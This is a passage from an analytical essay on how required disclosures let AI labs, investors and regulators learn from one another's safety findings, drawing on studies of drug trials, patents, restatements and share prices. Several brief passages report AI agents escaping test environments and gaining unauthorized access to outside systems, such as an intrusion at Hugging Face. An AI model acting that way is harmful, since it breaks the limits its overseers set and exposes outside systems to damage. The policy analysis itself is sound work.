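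Without the details, people also grew alarmed. Some speculated online that attackers would soon be able to break into banks and much of the internet, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity stocks soared. Even informed advice was hard to reconcile. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common cryptographic methods, while the NSA suggested a larger version of RSA as a stopgap.

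Still, the warning gave network operators what they most needed. The newer standards rest on different mathematics, so an operator can switch to them without knowing which older method is weak. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. A regulator can keep a flaw secret and still share the remedy when one remedy covers every likely flaw, but AI incidents rarely have such a remedy. A lab told only to "improve its test environments" would not know to look for an open internet connection.

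### Who told whom

The route the information took is only partly public. The government heard from both labs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of a discovery from its US partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the NSA. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Prince said that Cloudflare had also been briefed but did not say by whom.

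It is not known which lab reported first, or whether either knew about the other's finding when it reported its own. The word "separately" in the joint statement suggests that the discoveries were independent, but the labs might have discussed them before going to the government, or learned of each other's work from officials. It is also not known how much Google, Microsoft and the other companies that publicly supported the NSA's advice had heard about the findings. The joint statement mentions no law requiring the labs to report.

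These gaps matter for judging whether the government pooled the labs' knowledge or only collected it. If officials told each lab what the other had found, both could have strengthened their safeguards against models that search for such weaknesses. If the labs had to learn of each other's findings on their own, then for a time only the government knew both.

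## What rivals learn from each other's required disclosures

Sharing a lesson with other companies helps only if they act on it. The AI record is still short, but companies in other industries have had to publish accounts, drug trials and patent applications for decades, and researchers have tracked how competitors responded. Competitors read these disclosures and change their plans, most of all when a project very similar to their own has failed.

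### Reading a rival's accounts

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the US must file accounts and other reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them online. Steve Ballmer, a former chief executive of Microsoft, said in 2017 that the annual filing was where to look for an in-depth understanding of Amazon or Apple. The SEC's servers record every download. In *Information flows among rivals and corporate investment*, Bernard, Blackburne and Thornock (2020) traced downloads from 2004 to 2015 to 579 companies and saw which competitors each one looked up.

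On average, a company downloaded about one filing per competitor per year, and in at least half of the pairs of companies and competitors, the company downloaded none. These figures are low partly because the researchers counted even minor competitors.

If a company downloaded about five more of a competitor's filings in a year, its odds of buying that competitor the following year were 55% to 61% higher. A chance of 1 in 1,000 would become about 1.6 in 1,000. Companies that downloaded more filings also moved their spending on equipment and research closer to the competitor's, although the result for research depended partly on a few extreme cases. Their products became less similar to the competitor's.

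Reading the filings may not have caused these decisions, because a company that already plans to buy a competitor will study its filings first. Bernard and colleagues have stronger evidence on why companies read rivals' filings. After a budget dispute in Congress led to cuts in US government spending from 2011, companies that relied on government contracts downloaded about 59% fewer of their rivals' filings, relative to other companies. They apparently read most when they had something to invest in. An AI lab may likewise study a competitor's system card mainly for commercial clues.

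Private companies in the US don't have to publish accounts, but they can read those of public competitors. Badertscher, Shroff and White (2013), in *Externalities of public firm presence*, compared industries with many and few public companies. Private companies responded more strongly to investment opportunities in industries with more public companies, which fits the idea that other firms' disclosures reduce uncertainty. But analysts and journalists also write more about such industries, which may also differ in how fast they grow or how easily firms can borrow. Required accounts may therefore explain only part of the difference.

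### Acting on false accounts

A public company that finds a significant error in its past accounts has to publish a correction, called a restatement. Durnev and Mangen (2008), in *Corporate investments*, studied the competitors of 713 firms that announced restatements between 1997 and 2002. Relative to a benchmark group of companies, these competitors invested 3% to 16% less in each of the next three years.

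Durnev and Mangen argue that competitors had relied on the original figures and cut back when they learned that their own projects were worth less than they had thought. If so, competitors should have cut more when the correction was worse news for them, and share prices suggest that they did. A competitor whose shares fell by a further 2.5% on the announcement later reduced its investment by a further 5.9% of the average. The restating firm's own share price also predicted the cuts, especially if the firm had a large market share or its shares usually moved with the competitor's.

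False figures can do a lot of damage. In June 2002, the telecommunications company WorldCom revealed that it had overstated its income by $3.8 billion, mostly by recording everyday network costs as investments. Competitors that believed the figures had probably overestimated the value of new customers and paid too much to win them. A former chief executive of AT&T blamed WorldCom's fraud for the decision to sell AT&T's cable business.

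The main doubt about Durnev and Mangen's study is that a restatement can also make investors distrust a whole industry. Competitors would then find it harder to raise money and would invest less even if they had learned nothing about their own projects. Durnev and Mangen adjust for this, but the effects of distrust and learning are hard to separate. A company may also cut investment because a rival did, rather than because of the restatement itself. *Decomposing the Spillover Effects of Financial Restatements on Corporate Investment* (Ditzen, Grieser and colleagues, 2026) treats these chains of reactions among competitors as a separate effect with different implications for disclosure policy.

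### When a rival's drug fails

The closest parallel to news of a dangerous AI model is news of a failed drug trial. In 2018 the drug company Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO blocker, citing epacadostat's failure. Bristol-Myers Squibb ended three trials of another IDO blocker, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

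*Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) tested whether such reactions are common. The study covers 10,639 projects, each a drug for a particular disease, that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works in patients, and about 16% of the projects that start it end in approval. Krieger compared projects in the six months after a competitor's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose developers had not just learned of one.

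When developers learned that a rival's drug had failed, they became 109% more likely to end their own project if both drugs targeted the same disease through the same biological mechanism. Developers ended 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so about 2.4% would end within six months without the news and about 5% with it. If the drugs used the same mechanism for different diseases, the increase was only 17%. If they targeted the same disease through different mechanisms, the failure had no effect on average, though developers with few competitors became more likely to continue.

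Similar drugs may fail at about the same time for the same reason, even if neither company learns from the other. Krieger checked for this by looking only at projects too young to have finished their first phase II trial, and by leaving out those close to the end of their own trials. The results barely changed. Developers also did not begin dropping projects before the competitor's announcement. Coincidence is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, although a company's own early results could still have contributed in some cases.

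By a rough estimate, drug developers redirected more than $2 billion of research spending because of what they learned from competitors. Krieger does not claim that all these decisions were wise, and some developers may have abandoned drugs that would have worked.

The disclosure rules help explain why competitors could learn so much. Drug companies have to register trials in a public database, including the drug and the disease. Everyone then knows that a result should eventually exist, which makes it harder for a company to hide a bad one. AI labs have no duty to register evaluations in advance.

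Even with registration, rivals cannot always tell what happened to a project. Of the projects that Krieger could follow for long enough, companies officially ended 37% within eight years and moved 20% to the next phase. Many of the rest were "zombie" projects, which companies had neither advanced nor officially stopped.

### Why similar projects respond more

A competitor's failure suggests that the science is less promising, but it also leaves one fewer rival in the market. Suppose a company thinks its drug has a 30% chance of working and would be worth 100 if it did. The expected value of 30 exceeds the 25 it costs to finish the trial, so the company continues. The table shows how three kinds of failure could change that decision, and the last column gives the effects Krieger measured.

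| Competitor's failed drug | Chance that the company's own drug works | Value if it works | Expected value | Decision at a cost of 25 | Measured change in the rate of ending projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same disease, same mechanism | 20% | 110 | 22 | Stop | +109% |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 28% | 100 | 28 | Continue | +17% |
| Same disease, different mechanism | 30% | 110 | 33 | Continue | No significant change |

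The failure of a near-identical drug lowers the company's estimate of its own drug's chances most, because the two drugs rest on almost the same hypothesis. A failure in another disease is less informative, because a side effect that rules out a drug for one group of patients may be acceptable in another. Such a failure changes the decision to continue only for projects that were already marginal, such as one with remaining costs of 29.

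A company's reaction also depends on how much it knows from its own tests. In Krieger's model, a company's estimate of its chance of success is

p = u × (public evidence) + (1 − u) × (its own evidence),

where u is the share of uncertainty about the project that its own tests have not yet resolved. If a competitor's failure lowers the public evidence by 10 points, a company with u = 0.8 lowers its estimate by 8 points and one with u = 0.2 by only 2. The data fit this pattern. Companies whose drugs had already reached phase III, the final stage of trials, did not react to failures in phase II.

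For AI, the equivalent of a shared mechanism is a shared training method or test environment. A lab should take a rival's bad news more seriously if it trains its models the same way than if it merely sells to the same customers. The phase III result also suggests that a lab that has tested its model extensively may dismiss a competitor's warning, even when its own tests could not have detected the problem.

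Seeing competitors' results may also encourage companies to take more risk. Developers with many rivals using the same mechanism were about 24% more likely to end a project at any given time. Krieger thinks they started weaker projects because they expected rivals' results to warn them early if the idea was bad. Companies may also crowd into the same approach to benefit from one another's results, so fewer alternatives get tested. If AI labs did this, they would have more mistakes in common.

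### Publishing patent applications sooner

Patent applications contain more technical detail than accounts or trial announcements. US law requires a description clear enough for a skilled person to make and use the invention. Until 2000, however, an application could stay secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventor's Protection Act required applications filed on or after November 29, 2000 to be published after 18 months. Inventors could opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad, and 8.6% of successful applicants did. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed the rule, arguing that it would harm inventors.

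*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US patents with their European "twins", applications for the same inventions at the European Patent Office. Europe had always published after 18 months, so only the US patents became public sooner. The 2022 version puts the change at about two years, and the 2023 version at about a year and a half.

After the change, later patents cited the US versions 14.7% more over ten years, relative to their European twins, or about two extra citations for a typical patent in the sample. The first citations also came at least 25% sooner after filing. Part of this speedup is automatic, because inventors can rarely cite an application they can't see. The increase in total citations is better evidence of learning, because Hegde and colleagues counted them from the date each patent became public.

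Earlier publication also appears to have reduced duplication. Technical overlap fell by 2.1% among the most similar patents and rose among more distantly related ones. Inventors seem to have borrowed more ideas from neighboring fields and repeated less of what others had already done. However, the drop among the most similar patents showed up in several measures based on patent categories, but not in one based on the patents' text.

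The inventions were already public in Europe, so the comparison captures only the extra effect of publishing them in the US, which probably makes the estimates too low. When Hegde and colleagues instead used the inventions' Japanese twin patents, which few American inventors could read, the increase in citations was larger. Citations are an imperfect measure of learning, because an inventor can cite a patent without having used it.

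It is harder to tell whether early publication made companies less willing to invent. Hegde and colleagues found that research spending rose by 4% at companies in fields where the rule brought publication forward by about 16 months more than elsewhere. That result covers only public companies during the technology boom and crash around 2000, and it averages together two groups that Kim and Valentine (2021) separated in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*. They found that innovation increased at firms whose rivals revealed more under the law and decreased at firms whose own secrets reached competitors.

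The two studies are compatible if the firms that learned gained more than the exposed firms lost. European rules requiring firms to publish their accounts similarly helped related firms but discouraged innovation at the firms that had to publish. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation* (2025) describes a theoretical model of when regulators have to accept this trade-off. In the model, a mandate may be unnecessary if outsiders can believe what firms disclose voluntarily. Otherwise, a mandate helps firms learn from each other but weakens their incentive to innovate.

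Patent law rewards inventors for publishing. An inventor whose application is public can later claim royalties from anyone who used the invention before the patent was granted. Publication also establishes early who had the idea first, and Kadowaki and Nagaoka (2024) point out in *Early Disclosure and Patent Value* that this helps inventors profit from it. An AI lab that publishes a dangerous finding gets no comparable right, so the effect of patent publication on research spending may be a poor guide to how labs would respond to mandatory disclosure.

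### Four conditions for learning

These studies suggest that companies learn most from a disclosure when it comes from a similar company, is specific, arrives in time and contains verified facts. No single study tested all four conditions, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Of the factors that make a rival's disclosure useful, similarity between the two firms has the best evidence, because Krieger measured the difference directly. But similarity can also make a disclosure less useful if the reader already knows most of what it contains. Bernard and colleagues found that reading a competitor's filings predicted a takeover more strongly when the two companies' products were less alike. The most useful source may therefore be a firm that faces the same danger as the reader but has investigated it differently.

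A short disclosure can still give competitors specific information. Drug companies often give only a general reason for ending a project, such as weak results or side effects, but competitors can use it because they know from earlier disclosures which mechanism the drug relied on. A report that an AI model misbehaved is much less informative when readers don't know how the lab trained or tested it.

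The speed of disclosure mattered for patents, where the main change was the date of publication. In the drug study, most of the reaction to the failure of a competitor's near-identical drug came within six months. A warning that arrived a year later would have reached many developers after they had spent the money it could have saved.

Verification mattered most in the study of restatements, because competitors had acted on figures that turned out to be wrong. WorldCom's published accounts were more persuasive, and therefore more harmful, because they were detailed and came from a close competitor. Patent applications also become public unverified, before the patent office has decided on them, but readers can often test a technical description, while a competitor's costs are very hard to check from outside.

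### How AI disclosures compare

Few of the disclosures that AI laws require meet all four conditions:

| Disclosure | Can a rival tell whether it applies to its own models? | Specific? | Timely? | Verified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Partly | Rarely | Reviewed yearly | No outside check until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |
| System card | Partly, because labs keep most training details secret | Often on scores, less on methods | At release, after any internal use | Mostly the lab's own tests |
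| Illinois audit | Partly | Yes, apart from redactions | Yearly | By an auditor the lab hires |
| California's yearly incident summary | Hardly, because it is anonymous | Probably not | Up to a year late | The state reviews the reports behind it |
| Voluntary incident announcement | Yes, if it gives the cause | Often | From a day to several months | Sometimes, by a victim or outside investigator |
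| Capability forecast, if published | Partly | If it names a capability | Before training | Not until the model exists |

OpenAI's voluntary July 2026 announcement did best, meeting all four conditions, although the state laws do not require such announcements. It prompted a search at Anthropic, the kind of reaction Krieger found among drug developers, though this is only one case. California's incident reports could also meet the conditions if the state passed on their contents promptly and in enough detail.

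System cards could become more useful if labs disclosed more about how they trained their models. Google did this unusually well in its October 2026 report on its training mistake, because any lab that penalized its models' written reasoning could tell that the report's warning applied to it.

Legislators could also require labs to publicly register major safety evaluations before running them, as drug companies do with trials, so that outsiders would know which results to expect. But a lab could skip a test to avoid registering it, whereas drug companies need their trials for approval. Registration would therefore work best for tests that the law or the lab's own safety plan already requires.

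### Learning about danger can cost money

Most of these studies measure investment, takeovers or inventions rather than safety. Stopping a drug trial may spare patients from harm, but Krieger counted the projects that ended and did not measure whether patients avoided injury.

The companies in these studies usually profited from what they learned. A drug developer that ends a hopeless project, for example, saves the rest of the trial's cost. But an AI lab that takes a warning seriously may have to spend more on testing or delay a profitable model, and could lose customers to a competitor that ignores the same warning.

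Suppose a rival's report convinces a lab that its own model has a 5% chance of causing a serious accident. The accident would cost the lab 100 and everyone else 900, and preventing it would cost the lab 10. Prevention would save society an expected 50 but the lab only 5, so a lab that considered only its own losses would leave the model unchanged even though it believed the report. It would act only if legal liability or a regulator's order made it bear more of the expected harm, or if the fix cost less than 5.

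## What investors infer about the whole industry from one firm

An AI lab that believes a rival's warning may still ignore it, because much of the harm from an accident would fall on others. Investors could give the lab a reason to act if one lab's bad news made them doubt its rivals too. A company whose share price falls raises less money from each new share it sells, and its employees' shares lose value. Economists call it an information transfer when news from one firm changes beliefs about another.

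In an early study of information transfer, published in 1981, George Foster found that when one company announced its earnings, the shares of others in the same industry tended to move in the same direction.

### How an event study works

Researchers measure these reactions with an event study, which compares a share's movement on the day of some news with the movement they would have expected without it. Suppose a lab's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day a rival announces a break-in by its AI agents, the market falls 1% and the lab's shares fall 4.5%. The market alone would explain a fall of 1.5%, so the rest is the abnormal return:

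−4.5% − 1.5 × (−1%) = −3%.

If a share's abnormal return is typically about 2% in either direction on an ordinary day, an abnormal return of −3% may be due to chance. Averaging five labs' shares would reduce this noise to about 0.9% if their movements were independent, but only to about 1.5% if the correlation between them were 0.5. Researchers therefore prefer to study many events on different days.

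### Why rivals sometimes gain

Bad news about one firm can hurt or help its rivals. Suppose investors learn that a lab's agents escaped from a test environment. If they conclude that other labs' agents could do the same, they might value those labs 3% less. If they also expect customers to leave the first lab for its rivals, they might add back 2%. The rivals' shares would then fall by 1%, and an event study could not distinguish this fall from one caused by a minor shared problem that made no customers switch.

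In a 1992 study of bankruptcies, Larry Lang and René Stulz found that competitors lost about 1% of their value on average when a company in their industry announced its bankruptcy. But in industries with few firms and little debt, competitors gained. The AI industry has few leading developers, so a lab might gain from a rival's ordinary failure.

Anthropic has warned investors that a serious failure at one AI developer could hurt the others. In the document it filed before selling shares to the public, it said that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if its own models did no harm (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

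### Accidents and data breaches

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Joanne Hill and Thomas Schneeweis found in 1983 that shares in other electric utilities also fell, and fell further for utilities with nuclear plants than for those without. Investors had good reason to treat the two groups differently, because regulators soon shut down other reactors from the same manufacturer for checks.

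A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. A 1994 study by Walter Blacconiere and Dennis Patten found a significant fall in the share prices of 47 other chemical companies after the leak. Companies that had already disclosed more about environmental matters in their financial reports lost less. If investors treated AI labs the same way, a lab could limit its losses from a rival's accident by disclosing its own risks early. But the companies that disclosed more may also have been better run, and investors may have been responding to that.

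Consumer scandals can spread in the same way. Akbar, Ho and Truong (2025) cite the 2008 scandal over melamine in milk powder made by the Chinese company SanLu as an example of one company's failure hurting others.

Data breaches are a closer parallel to the AI incidents of 2026. After criminals stole customer data from Target in 2013, other US retailers' shares fell, according to a 2017 study by Saim Kashmiri, Cameron Nicol and Liwu Hsu. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that companies' own returns dropped and selling increased when they disclosed their first hacking incident, but describes the reaction as short-lived. A brief fall gives managers only a weak reason to spend money on security.

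### Whether the other companies improved their controls

A fall in share prices improves safety only if companies respond by fixing something. In *The Role of Peer Events in Corporate Governance*, Ashraf (2022) examined whether companies improved their internal controls after breaches at other firms in the same industry. Ashraf measured this by counting material weaknesses, which are flaws in a company's controls serious enough to let a major error into its accounts.

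Breaches at peer companies were associated with fewer later material weaknesses at companies that had not been breached, according to the abstract in ScienceGate's *material weaknesses*. The result held when Ashraf analyzed changes over time, and the study controlled for unobserved differences between companies, including those that varied over time.

This is encouraging for AI, because companies appear to have acted on a problem they had not suffered themselves. But material weaknesses concern financial reporting, so the result does not show that the companies became harder to hack. Fewer reports could also partly reflect less searching, because companies and their auditors can only report the weaknesses they find.

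The share price need not have caused the improvement Ashraf found, either. Managers might have acted because they read about the breach, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement in July 2026, when neither company had publicly traded shares.

### How shares reacted to AI news

The largest reaction to news from one AI developer came in January 2025, and the news was about cost rather than safety. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivaled leading American ones and apparently cost much less to train. Investors inferred that AI companies might need fewer expensive chips. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion, and the Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3%. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the index, its abnormal return was about −11%. This estimate understates the reaction, because Nvidia was a large part of the index.

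DeepSeek had published the low training cost of an earlier model a month before the crash. Investors had the figure but did not act on it until the new model drew attention to the company. A safety finding deep in a long system card could similarly go unnoticed.

The Nasdaq lost 147 points on September 14, 2026, after the leaders of several AI companies warned that development had to slow down to prevent threats to humanity, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). That was less than a quarter of the 612 points it had lost after DeepSeek's release. Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets* reports that shares in chipmakers and the technology investor SoftBank also fell.

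These falls don't show that investors had become more worried about catastrophe. A slowdown would reduce demand for chips even if the warnings were wrong, and investors may have expected stricter regulation. The executives were also giving opinions rather than disclosing a test result or an incident.

Investors' reactions to the summer's incident reports are harder to measure, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. A researcher could instead study large public companies with AI businesses, but their other businesses would dilute the effect. If an AI division makes up 10% of a company's value and bad news cuts the division's value by 20%, the company's value falls by only 2%.

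### What bond prices suggest

Government bonds offer another way to study investors' beliefs about AI. In theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill everyone, so both beliefs should raise the long-term interest rates that governments must offer to attract investors.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, using 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. Yields, the annual returns that bonds offer at their current prices, fell around these dates. The average fall exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and lasted about six weeks. It was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

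To check whether chance could explain the fall, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Using 15 trading days on either side of each release, and correcting for the number of bonds tested, they got a p-value of 0.039. If releases had no effect and their timing was random, a result at least this extreme would appear about 4% of the time. With 30 days on either side, the p-value rose to 0.132, which most economists would not call significant. A second test, which shifted the bond data in time, gave weaker results for both periods.

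The fall in yields has several possible explanations. In the simplest model, each percentage point of expected growth adds about two points to interest rates, while each point of annual extinction risk adds one. The average release would then mean either

- a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth, or
- a fall of 0.098 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, which could be either extinction or a world of limitless abundance.

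Investors may therefore have become less afraid of catastrophe, less hopeful about abundance or less optimistic about ordinary growth. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that the fall may not mean lower growth expectations. As Andrews and Farboodi describe their account, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer.

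*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) examines why bond yields fell when theory predicts a rise. It builds on a 2025 version of a paper by Andrews and Farboodi, who report that it found yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. Bond markets seem to respond to AI news, but a regulator could not use them to tell whether investors consider a new model dangerous.

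### Which labs are publicly traded

By December 2026, most of the leading US labs belonged to publicly traded companies. Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had been public for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June and Anthropic on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

OpenAI, the lab behind the Hugging Face intrusion, was still private, so it had no share price that could fall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027.

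Companies that sell shares to the public in the US must describe the main risks to investors. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages of its filing to them, while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta when it went public. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that AI might advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models and make them safe.

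The length of a company's risk section is a poor measure of what investors can learn from it. Companies have a reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders may sue over one they leave out. Such a list does not show which dangers are likely, and rivals cannot use it to search their own records.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that the filing says little about risks to anyone but investors and that AI companies need a second prospectus for the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger so that it would look like a normal company. Mowshowitz still found useful commercial figures in the filing, such as roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. Securities law thus gave rivals fairly precise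 information about Anthropic's spending but much vaguer information about its models' dangers.

### Reporting AI incidents to investors

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, want companies to disclose AI risks in more detail in their securities filings. When they republished the article as *Govern AI Like a Market, Not a Messiah*, they named two existing forms companies could use: the 10-K, an annual report, and the 8-K, which announces important events soon after they happen. Companies already use the 8-K to report cyber incidents that matter to investors.

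An AI version of the cyber rule would have clear advantages for pooling knowledge of AI risk. The reports would name the company and reach rivals, regulators and investors at the same time. A company that lied in a report could face lawsuits and SEC penalties. Companies already read their competitors' filings, where the warnings would appear.

But the rule would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion or Anthropic to report its break-ins, because both companies were private at the time. Meta was public, but it would have had to report its August case only if it judged the case important to investors.

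That test requires companies to disclose less as they grow. Anthropic was briefly worth more than $2 trillion on its first day of trading. A loss of $1 billion, which can count as catastrophic damage under California's law, would be less than 0.05% of that. A small incident could still matter to investors if it hurt the company's reputation, but the company would be the first to judge whether it did. A better rule for safety would define reportable AI incidents by what the model did, such as gaining unauthorized access to an outside system, rather than by their cost to shareholders.

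The cyber rule also lets companies omit technical details if disclosing them would interfere with their response to an attack. If an AI rule did the same, a rival might learn that an incident had occurred but not what to look for in its own systems.

Strauss and O'Reilly would leave runaway superintelligence out of company filings. But they also argue that filings should cover whatever moves markets, and share prices fell in September 2026 after warnings about threats to humanity. Anthropic's filing does cover such threats.

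### Why prices leave out the worst outcomes

Share prices can combine what many investors know, because each investor trades on their own information. Employees of a lab often know the most about its models, but securities law generally bars them from trading on important information the company has not disclosed, so their knowledge mostly has to become public before it can affect the price. Investors need disclosure rules to learn about dangers inside a lab, so the share price cannot replace those rules.

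Limited liability causes another problem. Shareholders can lose what they invested, but they don't have to pay for damage that exceeds the company's assets. Suppose a lab is worth $1.5 trillion, has a 1% chance of causing an accident, and would have to pay for all the harm it could afford:

| Harm from the accident | Expected harm | Fall in the lab's value |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
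| $1.5 trillion | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| $15 trillion | $150 billion | $15 billion |
| $150 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |

The share price differs between the first two accidents but not among the last three. Even the $15 billion fall is only 1% of the lab's value and would be easy to miss. By comparison, Anthropic's share price had fallen about 17% from its high by mid-afternoon on its first day of trading.

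Human extinction is harder still for markets to price. Suppose a careful lab's shares would be worth $100 if humanity survives and a reckless lab's would be worth $50. The reckless lab then creates a 10% chance of extinction. Shares would be worthless after extinction, so the careful lab's fall to $90 and the reckless lab's to $45. Both lose 10%, and investors have no new reason to prefer the careful lab. Andrews and Farboodi prove more generally that investors can't infer the chance of an outcome in which money is worthless from the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date.

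Investors who recognized a danger might still struggle to make a lab act on it. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This arrangement could protect safety spending from impatient shareholders, but it also prevents worried shareholders from outvoting the founders. Worried shareholders can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, but that would put little immediate pressure on a company that already had $131 billion on hand before its listing, by Mowshowitz's count.

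A lab that still needs to raise money is more exposed. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion after investors showed less interest than it expected. The report does not attribute their reluctance to concerns about safety, and concerns about price or profits could have had the same effect.

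## Capability forecasts and the risk of speeding up rivals

People can learn little from share prices about a danger that investors have not heard about. A lab could warn them months ahead by publishing its capability forecast, because it can see models and plans that outsiders cannot. But competitors would also learn from the forecast how far ahead or behind they are, and a lab that finds itself behind may skip safety work to catch up.

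### What outsiders have to guess

Outside forecasters work from released models, public test scores and estimates of how many chips each company has bought. They have to guess what a lab's unreleased models can do, how much computing power its next model will get, and how much of its research is already done by AI.

Those guesses can be badly wrong. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published a chart that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, which a forecaster extrapolating from released models would have missed. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

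The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, and that people had tended to overestimate the figure. The three state laws use the same number as their threshold for a frontier model. Some of the year's most capable models may fall below it, depending on how Anthropic counts the later stages of training. A regulator who trusted outside estimates would have assumed that the laws covered these models.

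Advance notice is also useful to people other than regulators. Belfield points out that outside testers could have staff ready when training ends, and that police, schools and job centers could prepare for a model's release. Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that labs measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data so that outsiders can judge whether AI research might start to accelerate itself.

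### Existing duties to forecast

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a forecast. Labs that sign it agree to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. They may also use estimates made jointly with other developers, so they could pool their forecasts before filing them. However, labs define their own risk tiers, so two labs' dates may refer to different events. Labs send the full estimates to the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary.

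The Code also requires labs to describe how they use a model, and how they expect to use it, to develop and test other models. California's confidential summaries cover the risks of internal use, and New York's law will require similar quarterly reports. A lab can file such a summary without predicting anything. Charnock and colleagues note that neither California's law nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use labs must disclose, so one lab could report how many hours its agents work unsupervised while another gave only general assurances.

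### What labs could disclose about internal use

To fill this gap, Charnock and colleagues list questions about internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They would start with four that they think cost labs little:

- Which worrying behaviors does the lab monitor, and how would it respond?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards cover the internal models?
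- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

Charnock and colleagues are more cautious about computing power. If a lab moved a large share of its chips from serving customers to running internal models, outsiders could infer that it was automating its research, and competitors might speed up their own automation in response. They would therefore have labs publish only rough summaries of how they use their computing power, and give the details to regulators or to evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements. Labs would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

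Disclosing internal AI use can also make rivals look slower than outsiders feared. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) measures how its researchers use AI agents. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google with outside estimates of the "task horizon", the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, extrapolations from public test scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

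Public tests use tidier tasks than real research does, so some of this gap comes from the kind of work rather than the pace of progress. But a rival that had believed the higher estimates would have had less reason to panic after reading the internal ones. Four days later, OpenAI released data that would have given such a rival more reason to panic.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers score it by its loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A loss of 0.99 means a typical probability of about 37% for the right answer, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

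*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each lab stop at a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to continue.

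Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of this calculation.

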